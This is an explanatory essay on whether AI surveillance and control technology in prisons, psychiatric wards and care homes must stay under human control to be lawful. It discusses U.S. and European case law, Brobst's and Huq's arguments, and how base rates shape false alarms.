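# Must Technology in State Institutions Stay Under Human Control to Be Lawful?

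## Which institutions, technologies and legal rules are in question?

Prisons, psychiatric hospitals and other places of confinement have long used machines such as closed-circuit cameras and door alarms to watch and restrain the people inside them. Newer equipment also interprets what it records. Software transcribes prisoners' telephone calls and flags phrases in them, and cameras alert staff when someone seems to be fighting. Lawyers disagree about how far such equipment may go and whether a person must stay in charge of it. In *The Metal Eye*, the American law professor Jennifer Brobst (2018) asks whether the United States would lawfully permit a prison, immigration detention centre, mental hospital or nursing home to run on remote technology alone, with artificial intelligence (AI) watching the residents constantly or replacing human contact altogether. She argues that courts should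 rebalance the state's interests against those of confined people, using psychological research on how much people need privacy. Her question raises the narrower one of whether such technology is lawful only if it works, and whether working includes enough human control to make sure that it does. The answer depends on facts about the institutions and their machines, and on a few legal tests, of which the main American ones are older than most of the technology.

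### Places that people cannot leave

A state institution is a place where the state confines people or houses them in its care: a prison, jail, detention centre, psychiatric hospital or state care home. These places serve different purposes, and people enter them for very different reasons, not always because of something they did. But nearly all residents have lost the ordinary ways of avoiding technology they object to. Unlike a shopper who dislikes a store's cameras, a prisoner cannot leave or choose another provider, and usually cannot refuse observation.

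The market for prison communications in the United States shows how complete that last loss is. Eiger, Migineishvili and colleagues (2026), in *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time*, cite an estimate that two companies, ViaPath and Securus, hold more than 80% of it. The prison signs the contract, and prisoners have to use the service it chose. In 2018 a lawsuit accused Securus of collecting location data, recordings and transcripts of prisoners' calls, including privileged calls with lawyers. The company settled, and the prison authority renewed its contract. Eiger and colleagues also interviewed 12 former prisoners and five relatives, who described pervasive surveillance and rules that changed without apparent reason. The researchers recruited this small group largely through advocacy organisations, so the interviews cannot show how common such experiences are. The prisoners'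 lack of choice, though, follows from the contracts.

Care homes fit the description less well. Brobst notes that several American states allow constant video surveillance of a nursing home resident's room only if the resident or a guardian consents. So legislatures can preserve a right to refuse inside an institution, although a guardian's consent is a weaker protection than the resident's own.

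The state owes a duty of care to the people it confines. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), Justice David Souter explained that prison officials must provide adequate food, clothing, shelter and medical care, and must take reasonable measures to keep prisoners safe, including from each other. He reasoned that the government has stripped prisoners of nearly every means of protecting themselves and cut them off from outside help. The duty of care is a large part of the case for surveillance, since staff can't prevent a suicide or an assault that they don't know about. It also limits surveillance, because the state must answer for what its equipment does to people who can't avoid it.

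Brobst cites a 2011 report that Oklahoma City chose a prison camera system for $384,000 over hiring 200 more guards at $10 million a year. A cost difference that large gives an institution a reason to buy machines that replace staff as well as machines that help them.

### Watching and controlling

Surveillance technology is equipment or software that observes people or infers things about them. Control technology restrains, sorts or sanctions people, or triggers such action. Using either can be a restrictive measure, meaning anything an institution does to limit a confined person's privacy, movement or contact with others.

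Most current examples involve surveillance. Call monitoring is probably the most developed. The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards* (2025) describes American prisons and jails looking to add AI tools that record and transcribe calls. One such system, Verus, has operated in eight states and, according to Eiger and colleagues, monitored 2.5 million calls in a year-long pilot in one New York county in 2021. Cameras that interpret behaviour are also in use. In The Korea Times' *Inside Korea's plan for AI-aided prisons* (2026), the head of South Korea's prison service said his country could learn from Japan's AI video analysis, which detects abnormal behaviour. Hospital wards have had similar systems for longer. Brobst describes video alert systems that watch the corridors of mental health facilities at night for signs of assault or self-harm. Between 2008 and 2012 she chaired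 the rules committee of a North Carolina mental health commission, which had to vote on whether remote surveillance could replace the person who sat near the bedrooms in a juvenile facility.

Wearable sensors are less well documented. The technology site Digital Trends reported an earlier scheme in Hong Kong for a wristband that tracks a prisoner's location and heart rate, alerts staff if the heart rate becomes irregular and sounds an alarm if the wearer tries to remove it. Patrol robots have reappeared more recently. Israeli defence agencies and the company Trexmatic tested robots that run on rails along the walls of Ela Prison in Be'er Sheva, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Security Robots Successfully Tested on Israeli Prison Walls* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards. The entry lists autonomous detection and tracking and "remote response" among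 the robots' capabilities, but does not make clear what the response would be or who would order it. Whether the robots are only surveillance technology depends on that response.

The same is true of many devices, because whether a device watches or controls people often depends on what the institution connects it to. A camera that recognises a fight and alerts an officer is surveillance technology, but it becomes control technology if the institution connects it to the door locks. Risk scores can likewise serve either purpose. South Korea plans software that would combine a prisoner's counselling, behavioural, disciplinary and medical records to find early signs of violence, self-harm or escape. Inferring these risks is surveillance, but if officers used the result to decide which wing the prisoner lives on, the software would be sorting people.

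Writing on this subject often cites two early examples, both weaker than they sound. The first is South Korea's robot prison guard. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korean robot prison guards* (2011) described a four-wheeled machine, five feet tall, that would patrol corridors and assess prisoners' mental states. A field trial then began at a prison in Pohang. According to Digital Trends' *Meet South Korea's new robotic prison guards*, the robot navigated on its own using tags along the corridor ceilings, while a human guard supervised it and could take over from a tablet computer. In 2018 Brobst still described the robots as under test, but she relied on reports from April 2012. None of these accounts gives the trial's results. The Korean prison service's plan, as described in August 2026, centres on software that analyses records.

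The second is Australia's Technological Incarceration Project, a scheme for detaining offenders at home. Brobst reports that the project had tested a system that monitors a person's speech and facial cues and delivers an electric shock if the person appears to be about to commit a violation. Her source is one news article from August 2017. There is no known evidence that any Australian authority adopted the system, and its later history is unclear. It is best treated as a proposal, but it is a useful example because a machine would monitor a person, decide whether a violation was imminent and inflict pain with nobody else involved.

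### How much the machine decides

For most legal purposes, it is enough to distinguish three levels of automation. At the lowest level, the machine produces an alert or a score, and a person decides what to do. At the next, the machine decides subject to human review, meaning a person examines each output and has the power to change it. At the highest, the machine decides alone.

South Korea's current plan, as described, belongs to the lowest level. Staff would receive the software's results as prompts for counselling or psychological treatment, and the commissioner, Lee Hong-yeon, told The Korea Times that AI analysis would not "solely" determine a prisoner's treatment or parole. Under that wording, an officer could sign every decision and still give the score nearly all the weight.

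An example of the middle level would be software that suspends a prisoner's telephone account when it flags a call, with an officer checking each suspension. The timing of the check matters a great deal. If the officer checks first, a person has considered the case before the prisoner is affected. If the officer checks the next morning, the suspension was a fully automated decision overnight, because it took effect before anyone had considered the individual case. Later review can restore a telephone account well enough, but it can't undo an electric shock, so the Australian device, which would leave no time for a check beforehand, belongs at the highest level. Some of the machines in American patent filings would also belong there. The digital-rights group EFF has described an application for prison robots that could use force, while warning that a filing shows a company's interest in an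 idea and doesn't prove that a product exists.

The level applies to a particular decision, not to a whole machine. The robot in Pohang steered itself, but in dealing with prisoners it could only alert a human controller. Human control includes human review, as well as directing a system, overriding it and switching it off.

### Prison rules and the courts' deference

American courts apply a general test to prison rules that burden constitutional rights, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Turner v. Safley* (1987). The case concerned two Missouri prison regulations. One barred most letters between prisoners at different institutions. The other let prisoners marry only for "compelling" reasons, which generally meant a pregnancy or the birth of a child. The lower courts had struck down both under strict scrutiny, which allows a restriction to go no further than necessary. The Supreme Court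 chose a milder standard, under which a prison rule is valid if it is "reasonably related to legitimate penological interests", meaning proper aims of imprisonment such as security and rehabilitation.

Judges weigh four factors in deciding whether a prison rule that restricts a right is reasonable. The rule must have a valid, rational connection to a legitimate, neutral aim. Judges also consider whether prisoners keep other ways of exercising the right, and how accommodating the right would affect guards, other prisoners and the prison's budget. Finally, they look for an obvious alternative that would fully respect the right with almost no burden on the prison, since the existence of one suggests that officials have overreacted. Officials need not show that they chose the least restrictive measure available.

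The Court upheld the ban on letters because officials had testified that gangs used the mail to plan escapes and assaults, and prisoners could still write to people who were not in other prisons. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, wanted proof that letters had led to an escape plot or violence at that prison, but the majority held that a logical connection was enough. The marriage rule failed even this lenient test. Officials said it would prevent violent "love triangles", but nothing in the record suggested that it would, and the prison could have allowed marriages unless the warden found a threat to security.

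Part of the Court's reasoning is now dated. The prisoners had proposed that staff monitor the letters instead of banning them, and the Court rejected this partly because officials testified that they could not read them all. Software can now process far more letters and calls than mailroom staff could. A prisoner might therefore argue that a ban is no longer reasonable because monitoring has become practical, though a prison might use the same fact to defend monitoring everybody. The Court also worried that prisoners would write in code, and that concern applies to software too.

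The Court gave several reasons for such a lenient test, which together make up the doctrine of deference, the practice of accepting officials' judgment unless it is clearly unreasonable. Running a prison takes expertise, planning and money, which legislatures and executives have and judges lack. The separation of powers is another reason for judges to show restraint, especially when a federal court is reviewing a state's prisons. The Court also feared that strict scrutiny would make it harder for officials to anticipate trouble and try new solutions, because some court could always find a less restrictive way to do the job. Finally, a change that helps one prisoner may endanger others. Two years later, in *Thornburgh v. Abbott*, the Court applied the same test to publications sent to prisoners and again held that courts owe officials considerable deference.

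These are serious reasons, but they depend on officials exercising judgment from experience, which officials don't always do. Eiger and colleagues describe a programme at the state prison in Monroe, Washington, which from 1986 let prisoners buy computers and keep them in their cells. A new director ended it as a "security issue", but later acknowledged under oath that it had caused no threat. Software can also weaken the case for deference. If a supplier's program makes the assessment and the prison merely adopts it, a court that defers to the prison is deferring partly to the supplier, whose expertise the Court in *Turner* never considered. The opinion doesn't settle whether courts should defer less in such a case.

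Congress can limit institutions' discretion. The Berkley Center's *Turner v. Safley* explains that a federal statute now requires the government to justify any significant burden on religious exercise by a compelling interest and to use the least restrictive means. An institution whose cameras or software seriously interfered with prayer would have to meet that stricter test.

### Privacy in a cell

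The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. It applies only where a person has an expectation of privacy that society is prepared to recognise as reasonable. In *Hudson v. Palmer* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prisoners have no such expectation in their cells.

Russell Palmer, a prisoner in Virginia, complained that an officer had searched his cell and locker solely to harass him. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches does not apply inside a prison cell, so the officer's motive did not matter. Chief Justice Warren Burger cited the violence in American prisons, where prisoners had murdered more than 120 fellow inmates in 18 months, and the value of unpredictable searches.

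Before *Hudson v Palmer*, most federal appeals courts had recognised at least some Fourth Amendment protection in cells. Gardner (1985) criticised the decision for departing from those rulings and for what it meant for prisoners' privacy. If an officer may search a cell without any reason, a prisoner will struggle to argue that a camera or sensor in the same cell is an unreasonable search. However, the holding is about prison cells, and the Court did not decide what privacy a patient has on a psychiatric ward. In an earlier case, it had assumed, without deciding, that people awaiting trial keep a diminished expectation of privacy in their rooms.

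### Cruel and unusual punishment

Prisoners can also invoke the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments. A claim has two parts, and the Court defined the second in *Farmer*. Dee Farmer, a transgender woman in a federal men's prison, alleged that another prisoner beat and raped her within two weeks of her being placed in a penitentiary's general population, and that officials had known of the risk.

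The first part is objective and requires a sufficiently serious deprivation. If the complaint is that officials failed to prevent harm, the prisoner must show a substantial risk of serious harm. The second part concerns the official's state of mind, which must be one of "deliberate indifference". The Court equated this with recklessness in criminal law, meaning that the official knew of the risk and failed to take reasonable measures against it. A court may infer knowledge from the fact that a risk was obvious, but an official who proves ignorance is not liable, even if a competent official would have noticed the risk. An official who responded reasonably is also not liable, even if the response failed. Prisoners can ask a court to order a change before an injury occurs.

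The amendment concerns punishment, so it protects people convicted of crimes. Involuntary patients and people awaiting trial rely instead on the constitutional guarantee of due process.

### Article 8 in Europe

In European law, by contrast, prisoners keep their right to private life in their cells, under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Guidance from the Council of Europe, which drew up the convention, describes permanent video surveillance of a prisoner as a serious interference with privacy, citing a 2016 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights against Romania. The state must justify such an interference.

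Justification has three elements. Legality means that the measure has a basis in domestic law, and that people can find that law and reasonably foresee its consequences. Necessity means that the measure pursues a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, for relevant and sufficient reasons. Proportionality means that the intrusion is not excessive for that aim. Like American courts, the European court gives the authorities some latitude, which it calls a margin of appreciation. But if a camera runs day and night in a cell, an American prison can answer a Fourth Amendment claim by citing *Hudson*, while a European prison has to identify a law and a reason for the camera, and show that the reason justifies that much surveillance.

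In 2024, the Council of Europe also issued a recommendation to its member states on AI in prisons. Unlike the convention, it is not binding. It calls for the use of AI for safety, security and good order to be strictly necessary and proportionate, and to avoid harming the privacy and well-being of offenders and staff. It also rules out, under any circumstances, systems that intentionally cause physical or mental harm or suffering. A device built to deliver electric shocks could hardly meet that condition, however accurate its predictions.

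## What is the argument that lawful technology needs human control?

An American judge can decide a case under *Turner*, *Hudson* or *Farmer* without considering whether a human controlled the technology. Brobst thinks judges should consider this, but she says so in a single sentence near the end of a long article and leaves much of her reasoning implicit, so readers have to reconstruct some of the argument before they can assess it.

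### Autonomy, and a sentence about control

The article's central value is autonomy, by which Brobst means a person's ability to choose when to be alone and when to be with others. According to psychological research she cites, people despair in isolation, and also when they have so little privacy that they struggle to form an identity. An institution that ran entirely on remote technology could cause both harms at once, because its residents would always be watched and would rarely have company. Brobst starts with confined people because they have the least power to resist. She reasons that if even they have a right to this kind of autonomy, everyone else does too.

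Brobst doesn't oppose the equipment as such. A hospital patient who tends to wander may lose some privacy by wearing a tracking wristband, but the wristband can also let the patient move freely around the safe parts of a building, because staff will know if he or she enters an unsafe one. To separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones, she asks courts to weigh, in particular, how intense a measure is and whether a less restrictive one is available. Intensity depends on how long the measure lasts and whether it involves watching, listening or touching.

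While discussing the availability of other measures, Brobst writes that such equipment "must work", and that working includes "the ability for sufficient human control to ensure it works". This is a rule she recommends to judges, not a court's holding, and she cites no authority for it. The closest of the cases she mentions just before it concern faulty records. In 2017 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the state's procedure for correcting errors in a criminal-records database did too little to protect a claimant's liberty. In a California case, a federal judge regretted that the law didn't require the authorities to use cheap biometric identifiers, which would have spared a man repeated misidentification, but held that his Fourth Amendment claim failed as the law stood. Both cases bear on whether a system has to work, but as Brobst describes them, neither was decided on whether a person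 controlled it.

### The argument in four steps

With the rest of the article to fill it out, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A restrictive measure must be reasonable.
2. A measure that fails to achieve its purpose is not reasonable.
3. Without human control, nobody can ensure that a technology achieves its purpose.
4. Technology that serves as a restrictive measure must therefore stay under human control.

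The first premise restates the usual legal standard. The second has some support in *Turner*, where the Court struck down the marriage rule because nothing in the record connected it to safety. The third is a claim about people and machines, and it would be false if other machines could do the checking reliably.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises establish that a measure has to work, but the conclusion depends on the further claim that someone must be able to ensure that it works. A measure may work without anyone being able to ensure this, just as an alarm that nobody controls may still sound whenever it should.

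The argument therefore needs a further premise, that an institution may not impose a measure on people if it can only hope the measure will work. This premise is easier to defend in a prison or hospital than elsewhere, because the residents can't leave when a lock or an alarm fails. But it requires more of officials than *Turner* does, since the majority in that case upheld the ban on letters without proof of past trouble. A court that reasoned the same way might accept a supplier's test results without asking who supervises the machine afterwards.

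The term "human control" is also too broad for this argument. An engineer who tests the software every month and can withdraw it may do more to keep it working than an officer who approves each of its outputs. The argument supports whatever kind of control keeps the technology working, and that may not include human review.

### A means or a separate condition

Brobst's sentence can be read in two ways. Human control may matter only because it keeps the technology working, or it may be a separate condition that an institution has to meet even if the technology would work perfectly without it. The phrase "to ensure it works" favours the first reading, since it gives control a purpose, but other passages favour the second. Brobst writes, for instance, that a lack of control over AI surveillance, or the use of robots for discipline, should clearly raise constitutional claims, and she doesn't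 limit this to machines that malfunction.

Two invented cases help to separate the readings. In the first, a psychiatric hospital's software locks a patient's bedroom door when it predicts an assault and unlocks it once the danger has passed. Auditors find that it makes fewer mistakes than the nurses did. But nobody can open a door it has locked or shut the system down.

If control is a separate condition, the hospital is acting unlawfully, however good the software. If control is only a means, the hospital could lawfully use the system as it stands only if it knew that the system would cope with every emergency and never become less accurate. No hospital could know that. Predicting assaults well is only part of locking doors safely, and the auditors may not have tested what the system does if there is a fire or a patient has a seizure behind a locked door. The system may also become less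 accurate as the patients change or the supplier updates it. In practice, then, both readings require that somebody be able to stop the system.

The two readings differ over individual decisions. Suppose the hospital adds a switch and an override, and repeats the audit every month. On the means reading, it has probably done enough. Nurses don't need to approve each locking, especially if they make more mistakes than the software does. Someone who regards control as a separate condition could still insist that a nurse consider the patient before the door locks, or very soon afterwards.

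Suppose a jail has a sensor meant to alert staff when a prisoner attempts suicide. An officer directs the sensor, reviews every alert, and can overrule the sensor or switch the system off. The sensor misses six attempts in ten. The officer has complete control, but it does little good because a missed attempt produces no alert to review. If the jail has also stopped its regular rounds, the prisoners may well be less safe than before.

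The sensor is unlawful under both readings, because both require the technology to work. A jail can't defend faulty equipment by pointing out that an officer was in charge of it. The officer's control would have helped only if someone had noticed the missed attempts, switched the sensor off and brought back the rounds.

### Prisons need not choose the mildest measure

A prison might answer the whole argument by treating human control as a less restrictive way of using the same equipment. Under *Turner*, officials don't have to show that they chose the least restrictive measure available, so they wouldn't have to choose a supervised camera system over an unsupervised one. Brobst writes that a more restrictive measure "is not legally justified if a less restrictive means is available". That overstates American prison law, and she acknowledges elsewhere in the article that *Turner* declined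 to adopt such a test. The sentence makes better sense as part of her case for what courts should do.

Brobst wants to require prisons to use the least intrusive means, but judges have had reasons for resisting that principle. In *Johnson v. Phelan* (1995), a federal appeals court observed that a prison can always do something, at some cost, to make itself more habitable. If courts compared those costs and benefits, it reasoned, judges would be running the prisons. Congress has since limited judicial oversight of prisons further. Under the Prison Litigation Reform Act, the same principle applies to courts, which may order only the least intrusive remedy that will correct a violation.

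The objection is weaker against the means reading. A system that doesn't work has no rational connection to security, so it fails *Turner*'s test whether or not a milder measure exists. The separate condition is harder to defend in a prison, because a prisoner who relies on it is asking for human control over a system that already serves its purpose.

Outside prisons the law is sometimes closer to Brobst's view. In 2018 the Alaska Supreme Court held that before the state medicates a patient involuntarily, a court must consider the patient's best interests in light of any less intrusive treatment available. The case concerned a child in state care, and the Supreme Court found that officials had moved too quickly to a mood-stabilising drug when the child was depressed but not suicidal. A federal care programme for the elderly also permits restraints only after less restrictive measures have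 proved ineffective. So a patient who challenged a hospital for removing its staff from a decision could have more hope of success than a prisoner.

Even a prisoner can point to an obvious, easy alternative as evidence that officials have overreacted. Whether human control is an easy alternative depends largely on its cost, and cost is a major reason institutions buy this equipment. Labour accounts for more than half of a prison's operating costs, according to a book that Brobst cites. In her Oklahoma example, the camera system cost $384,000, about as much as the 200 extra guards would have cost for two weeks.

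By the same figures, a modest amount of human control seems affordable. Keeping one person at the screens day and night takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four full-time jobs. At $50,000 a year per guard, that comes to roughly $210,000 a year before cover for holidays and sickness, which is a small part of the saving. One person can't watch hundreds of cameras properly, and reviewing every output of a busy system would cost far more. But a prison that had saved millions on guards would struggle to argue that it couldn't afford anyone with the power to stop the machine.

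Courts accept cost as a legitimate interest, and so does Brobst. But she opposes intrusive measures that an institution adopts only because they are cheap and convenient, with no regard for their effect on residents. She also worries that saving money can undermine consent. A nursing home resident may agree to a bedroom camera because the home has already cut its staff and nobody would keep watch without it.

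### Huq's case for better machines

Some scholars doubt that people need a human decider. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) asked whether people should have a right to a human decision instead of an automated one when the state denies them a benefit or coerces them. He concluded that none of the four grounds he considered justifies a general right: overall accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and wider effects on society. He proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people it rates at a 20% risk of reoffending go on to reoffend. Huq uses the term more broadly, for a system that also respects due process, privacy and equality.

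On accuracy, he argues that machines often make fewer errors overall than people do in decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which plenty of past data exists, such as bail. He cites research on domestic violence cases which estimated that moving from judges' decisions to machine-led ones could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20% to 10%, though he notes that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict violence by a particular individual. Insisting on human judgement can also make results less accurate. In 2018, after pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgement, which found far fewer.

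The obvious argument for human control is that a person can catch a machine's mistakes. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She got the mistake corrected only because one conscientious official looked into it. Huq accepts that this was an injustice but warns against designing a system around one memorable case. A reviewer who corrects some errors will also introduce others, and the total may rise. In several studies of reoffending, including two of probation officers, professionals who overrode a statistical estimate made the predictions less accurate.

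Huq also points to the federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges grew sharply after the Supreme Court made the guidelines non-binding in 2005. This is weaker evidence than the studies of overrides, because researchers can check whether someone reoffended, but there is no correct sentence against which to count a judge's errors. Greater disparity may well be unfair, but it doesn't show that the guidelines were more accurate.

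If the studies of overrides apply to prisons and hospitals, they are strong evidence against requiring human review for the sake of accuracy, but much weaker evidence against other kinds of human control. Huq notes that people design, train and deploy these systems, so a right to a human decision can only mean a right to human judgement after the machine has classified someone. That is the right he rejects. His own proposal requires someone to find out whether the machine is well calibrated. The law professor Cary Coglianese, who largely agrees with him, explains in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that governments would have to test and validate their systems before using them and audit them repeatedly afterwards. Brobst could accept nearly all of this on the means reading.

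Coglianese also suggests that many people would prefer automated government, as they already prefer some automated services. Customers who use the online marketplace eBay's automated tool for resolving disputes are apparently more likely to return than those who never have a dispute. This is poor evidence about prisons, because eBay's tool has to please customers who can shop elsewhere, while a prison's software does not have to please prisoners, who cannot leave.

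Better calibration also won't remove errors caused by missing information. A confined person often knows something that the machine doesn't, for instance that the apparent fight on the camera was two friends playing. Huq concedes that human review can remove some of these errors, but doubts that the gain outweighs the errors that reviewers add. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes a narrower remedy, an individual right to challenge an AI decision, modelled on due process. Reviewers would then spend their time on disputed decisions and would hear the missing information. This could work well for a prisoner whose telephone account was suspended, but it would be little use to a patient whom software had locked in a room for an hour, because the hour would be over before anyone heard the challenge.

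### Objecting to a correct decision

People may object to a machine's decision even when they know it was correct, and the usual explanation is dignity. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the common argument that human judgement is so flawed that machines must be better. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so comparing error rates leaves out part of what matters.

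Huq discusses two older versions of this argument. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw held that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that losing the chance denies their self-worth. T.R.S. Allan linked the law's moral claim on citizens' allegiance with their participation in its procedures as responsible equals. Huq is unpersuaded, but says he may not have a complete answer to Allan. Applied to confinement, the argument would be that when the state locks someone in a room or inflicts pain, some person should have considered that individual, listened to any explanation and taken responsibility for the result. If that is right, human control is a separate condition of lawfulness, and the Australian shock device would be objectionable even if it never made a mistake.

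"Dignity" is a vague word, and it can support either side. Huq cites a survey that found five meanings of it in the US Supreme Court's opinions. He also questions whether decisions made by people respect dignity better than decisions made by machines. A hurried official may dislike the person in front of him, and having a powerful stranger examine one's faults can be humiliating in itself. Some people would be relieved to have a machine decide, because it would have no feelings about them.

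Brobst reports evidence that fits both views. When American airports introduced full-body scanners, travellers objected to guards seeing images of their bodies, and the authorities responded with software that marks suspicious objects on a generic outline. Replacing the human viewer protected the travellers' dignity. Some veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder have also found it comforting to talk to a machine. But some South Korean prisoners worried that the robot guards would handle them roughly and be unable to care why that mattered.

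These examples involve different kinds of harm. If the indignity is being looked at by another person, removing that person helps. Removing them doesn't help a prisoner who faces force or isolation, and who may want someone to notice that he is ill or frightened and stop. Dignity is therefore a stronger reason for human control over force and solitary confinement than over every scan or alert.

A person can also choose to be lenient. An officer who knows that a prisoner's mother has just died may overlook an outburst that software would correctly classify as a breach of the rules. Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can claim it as a right. This is a good answer to the claim that prisoners have a right to a human decision, but an institution that removed everyone capable of mercy would still become harsher.

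The legal case for such a right also remains unsettled. Shany (2023) describes how advocates have justified new human rights through moral claims, analysis of a problem and broad political support, and applies these criteria to the right to a human decision. The criteria are mostly descriptive, and political support can explain why a right gains recognition without justifying it. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is more sceptical. He examines the motives for the European version of the right, including accuracy and dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all counts. He argues that the law should also foster human agency in ways other than putting a person in the loop.

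His conclusion exposes a gap in Brobst's argument. She defends the residents' autonomy, but the control she asks for would normally belong to the staff. Giving a nurse an override gives the patient no more say about when to be alone. Human control does not guarantee company either, since an operator in a distant control room can supervise every decision without ever speaking to a resident. Nor does company require human control, because a nurse can sit with a patient while software makes all the decisions. To protect autonomy as Brobst understands it, an institution would have to give residents some choices of their own and keep enough staff for them to talk to, and human control of the machines would secure neither.

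### The people in control

Brobst recognizes that staff can abuse their position. After raising the prospect of uncontrolled surveillance and robotic discipline, she warns that human overseers may overreach by adopting new technology recklessly. She writes that technology is merely a tool, so it is open to the coercion and bias of the people who use it. She adds that unlawful force and medical neglect are easier to conceal when the agency that watches the residents also controls the recordings.

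Some designers have argued for reducing human involvement. The European Union's INDECT project, which studied automatic threat detection in public places, claimed that this would mean fewer mistakes and fewer opportunities to misuse information. The claim is plausible for the operators who sit at the screens. But removing them leaves in place the officials who decide where the cameras go, what counts as a threat and who sees the recordings. These officials may become harder to hold to account when fewer colleagues can see what they do.

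Human control can thus protect patients or endanger them, depending on who has it and who can see them using it. If a ward's software locks doors by mistake, patients need a nurse who can override it. But a nurse who can switch off the ward's cameras can do so before hitting a patient. The power to stop a machine therefore needs limits, such as a record of each use that ward staff can't alter and that someone outside the ward reads.

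## Must the technology be shown to work?

Brobst insists that the technology "must work". But a prison can buy a system whose accuracy nobody outside the supplier has measured, and an American judge will seldom ask to see the measurements. Part of the difficulty is that suppliers, officials and judges use "work" to mean several different things, so a device can work in the supplier's sense and still fail the person it monitors.

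### Four meanings of "work"

A camera in a hospital bedroom might be meant to alert staff when a patient tries to self-harm. At the most basic level, it works if it runs reliably, meaning that it stays on, stays connected and gets its alerts to somebody. An engineer can confirm this from the system's logs without knowing anything about self-harm.

A camera that runs all night may still respond to the wrong thing. If the software only detects sudden movement, it will alert staff to a patient having a nightmare and miss one quietly swallowing tablets. To find out whether it detects what the supplier claims, somebody has to compare its alerts with a reliable record of what happened, including the attempts it missed. Such a record is hard to get where staff rely on the camera.

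A technology may also work for one group of people but not for another. A supplier that tested its software on healthy adults can't assume that it will work as well on children or on frail patients, who move differently. "Validity" is the degree to which a tool measures or predicts what it is said to, for the people on whom it is used, so a tool can be valid in one hospital but not in another.

The hospital bought the camera to reduce self-harm. Even perfect detection will not do that if no nurse is free to answer the alert, or if patients learn to go into the bathroom, where there is no camera. To test whether the camera reduces self-harm, researchers have to compare wards that have it with similar wards that don't, preferably choosing at random which wards get it. A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, because a hospital that installs cameras after an unusually bad year will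 probably have a better year next, even if the cameras have no effect.

A device can have an effect without measuring accurately. A dummy camera records nothing but may still deter theft, and an ankle bracelet that misses half its wearer's drinking may keep him sober if he believes it detects all of it. An institution could defend such a programme by its results, but it could not fairly punish a wearer because of a particular reading unless that reading was right. What an institution needs to prove therefore depends on what it does with the output, and evidence that would justify installing a device may not justify locking someone up on the basis of its readings.

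### Rare events and false alarms

Even a valid device can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a system watches 1,000 residents for signs of self-harm, and on one night two of them harm themselves. The system catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, it will produce 1.8 true alerts (90% of 2) and about 10 false ones (1% of 998), so only about 15% of its alerts will be real.

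The general formula is short. Let *p* be the share of residents who harm themselves that night, *s* the share of real cases that the system catches and *f* the share of other residents that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are real is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The result is low mainly because *p* is tiny. If 20 of the 1,000 residents harmed themselves, the same system would produce 18 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so roughly 65% of alerts would be real. A supplier can therefore test its product on a ward where self-harm is common, report the results honestly, and still mislead a large prison where it is rarer about how many alerts will be real.

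Reducing false alerts helps far more than improving detection. A system that caught every case would raise the share of real alerts only from 15% to 17%, whereas one that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other residents instead of 1% would raise it to about 64%. Overall accuracy is not much of a guide either. The system in the example classifies 99% of residents correctly, but a system that never raised an alert would classify 99.8% correctly.

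A false-alarm rate also means little until the supplier explains whether it is per resident, per hour or per minute of video. The example assumes that the system judges each resident once a night. If it instead wrongly flagged 1% of residents every hour for eight hours, there would be about 80 false alerts by morning, and only about 2% of all alerts would be real.

Whether 15% is good enough depends on what each alert triggers. It can justify prompting staff to check on someone, but not restraining that person automatically. If each alert sends a nurse to look through a window, staff make about a dozen short visits a night and reach nearly everyone in danger, which seems fair even for the residents they wake. If each alert locks a door or brings officers in protective gear, the institution does this needlessly to about ten people a night, or some 3,600 times a year. The system would also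 miss about 73 cases a year, and an institution that had given up its night rounds might find them only in the morning.

### The evidence on three devices

There is hardly any evidence of this kind for software that monitors prisoners' telephone calls. The figure of 2.5 million calls for the Verus pilot is the number monitored, and it doesn't show how often the system's flags were right. Eiger and colleagues cite an earlier account of what it flagged, which included conversations containing the Spanish word for "lawyer" and others about the alleged concealment of COVID-19 in detention facilities. The software may have recognized words perfectly, but it did badly at detecting security threats in those instances, because a prisoner who mentions a lawyer is usually not threatening anyone and may be arranging a conversation that the prison has no right to hear.

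These anecdotes can't show how common such flags were. But there is even more reason to worry about false flags with calls than with self-harm. Suppose, for illustration, that one call in 10,000 concerned a serious threat, and that the software caught 90% of those calls and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Among 2.5 million calls, it would flag 225 correctly and about 25,000 wrongly, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. An independent test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could have people listen to a random sample of flagged and unflagged calls, without knowing which were which, and count the errors of both kinds. No such test of Verus appears to be public.

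Camera monitoring of psychiatric wards has attracted more research. Some hospitals in England use Oxevision, a system made by Oxehealth. An infrared-sensitive camera and software measure a patient's pulse and breathing from across the bedroom and alert staff to certain kinds of activity. Measuring a pulse accurately doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, so the important studies are those that measure outcomes. In 2024, Griffiths and colleagues published a review in *BMC Medicine* of research on surveillance technologies in inpatient mental health care, including systems of this type. They found 32 studies, rated half of them low in quality, and noted that nine declared a conflict of interest. Results for self-harm, violence and cost were weak or inconsistent, and the reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that the technologies achieve their intended purposes.

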